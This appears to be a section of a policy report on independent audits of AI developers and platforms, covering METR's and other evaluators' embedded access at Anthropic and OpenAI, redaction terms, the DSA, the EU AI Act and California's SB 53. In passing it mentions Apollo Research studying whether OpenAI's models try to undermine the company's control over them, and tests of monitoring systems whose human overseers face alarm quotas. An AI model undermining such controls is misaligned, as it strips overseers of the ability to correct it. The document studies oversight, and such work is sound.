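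Reviewers with only a little more access than the public can find mistakes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and also saw unpublished material. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its model, and METR found that the summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but someone who read only the summary would have been unlikely to notice it. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, but still agreed that the risk in question was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

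### Audits of platforms

In 2022 Meta published the results of an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which had examined the figures in Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence. EY concluded that the company had calculated them fairly and that Meta's internal controls worked.

This makes it unlikely that Meta invented or miscalculated the figures. But an auditor who repeats the calculation from the same labels cannot see the effect of the labellers' instructions, which lowered prevalence from 0.25% to 0.15% in the earlier example. The auditor would have to relabel a sample under a different rule to see that effect.

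The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. They must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and their fee must not depend on the result. The platform publishes the report but can remove confidential information from the public version. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

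Auditors with this access could look at reviewers' quotas and accuracy targets, but they might not report on them, because they assess compliance with the Act, which sets no limit on how many posts a reviewer may handle in a day. The Act does require these platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support.

Readers can use these numbers to roughly estimate workload. If a platform has 50 moderators for a language and they remove 10,000 posts a day, each removes about 200. The true workload is higher because the published counts leave out posts that moderators reviewed and left up. If one in five reviewed posts is removed, each moderator reviews about 1,000 a day. Readers could calculate this average directly if platforms published the total number of posts reviewed.

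### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about losing trade secrets. This concern is legitimate, but another person told Reuters that information a company wants to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risk.

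Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

An assessment that METR published three weeks later shows how much redaction can matter. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined data on performance, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

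METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's judgement of it.

METR was also free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with full editorial control would have had an obvious reason to remove that second judgment.

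Governments may have seen no more than the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. Byrne replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

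#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and request delays before publication. A delay can give engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but it can also stop the public from learning of a finding before the company releases the model, when the finding would be most useful.

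Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, using a handful of models and selected records. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

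Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

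OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

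#### Whether they examine overseers' targets

The assessments announced at both companies cover how models behave, how they are trained and the systems that monitor them. They do not list the targets or workloads of the people who approve agents' actions or respond to alerts. METR did look at staffing data and employee surveys at Anthropic, but to find out how fast research was moving.

Some of the planned work comes close. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitoring. If a person has to respond to the monitor's alarms, METR would need to know how many arrive per shift and how quickly managers expect an answer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. It mentions how a company responds to concerning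 behaviour, which clearly includes overseers' workloads.

The terms on interviews could make such problems hard to publish. If an employee told Apollo that a manager expects alarms to be cleared within a minute, and nobody had written this down, Apollo would need confirmation from OpenAI or support in the logs. If most alarms close after 50 to 60 seconds whatever their content, that would be fairly strong support. If the times vary, Apollo could only report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Reuters also reported that the companies were discussing having their own employees observe evaluators at work, and few people will describe pressure from a manager in front of a colleague.

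The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, so it is unclear what an auditor would audit. Human oversight seems easier to turn into such claims than most of AI safety. Within a week, an auditor could check a claim such as "Our reviewers caught 85% of 400 planted errors, with a median workload of 60 reviews a day."

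Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the White House's deadline of 31 December, under an accord they had signed voluntarily in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the controls must meet. Those standards could still cover overseers' targets and workloads.

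### Penalties and legal duties

Companies can face penalties for misleading safety reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November 2024, it admitted to submitting a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000.

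The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, but losing its permits cost it much more. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

Investigators could prove this omission because the car had recorded the dragging on video. But a company that coaches its drivers to take over late publishes a true figure. In the earlier example, the coached overseer did intervene only 70 times. So a penalty for false statements applies only if the company also has to disclose its instructions to drivers and leaves out the change.

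#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

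EU lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems already in use get more time. The list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so it probably covers VioGén. It does not include ordinary content moderation or coding agents.

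The word "authority" could matter, because if an employer disciplines people for overriding a tool too often, a regulator could argue that they lack the authority to oversee it. NaviHealth's target would have been a test case if the company had operated in Europe. But the Act does not require employers to publish override targets. It also does not limit how many decisions an overseer may handle in an hour, so a company could satisfy the design rules with a clearly labelled stop button and still give its staff ten seconds per case.

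#### Whistleblowers under California's SB 53

Regulators may learn about such targets only if an employee tells them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

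The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer at an AI company who finds that tired colleagues are approving an agent's actions without reading them might qualify if those actions could cause harm on that scale.

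A safety driver whose trainer tells her to brake later would not qualify, and neither would a content reviewer at a contractor or a case manager at an insurer. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. It would cover a driver who reports a falsified crash report, but it may not cover one who reports being told to brake later, because no law specifies when a safety driver has to take over.
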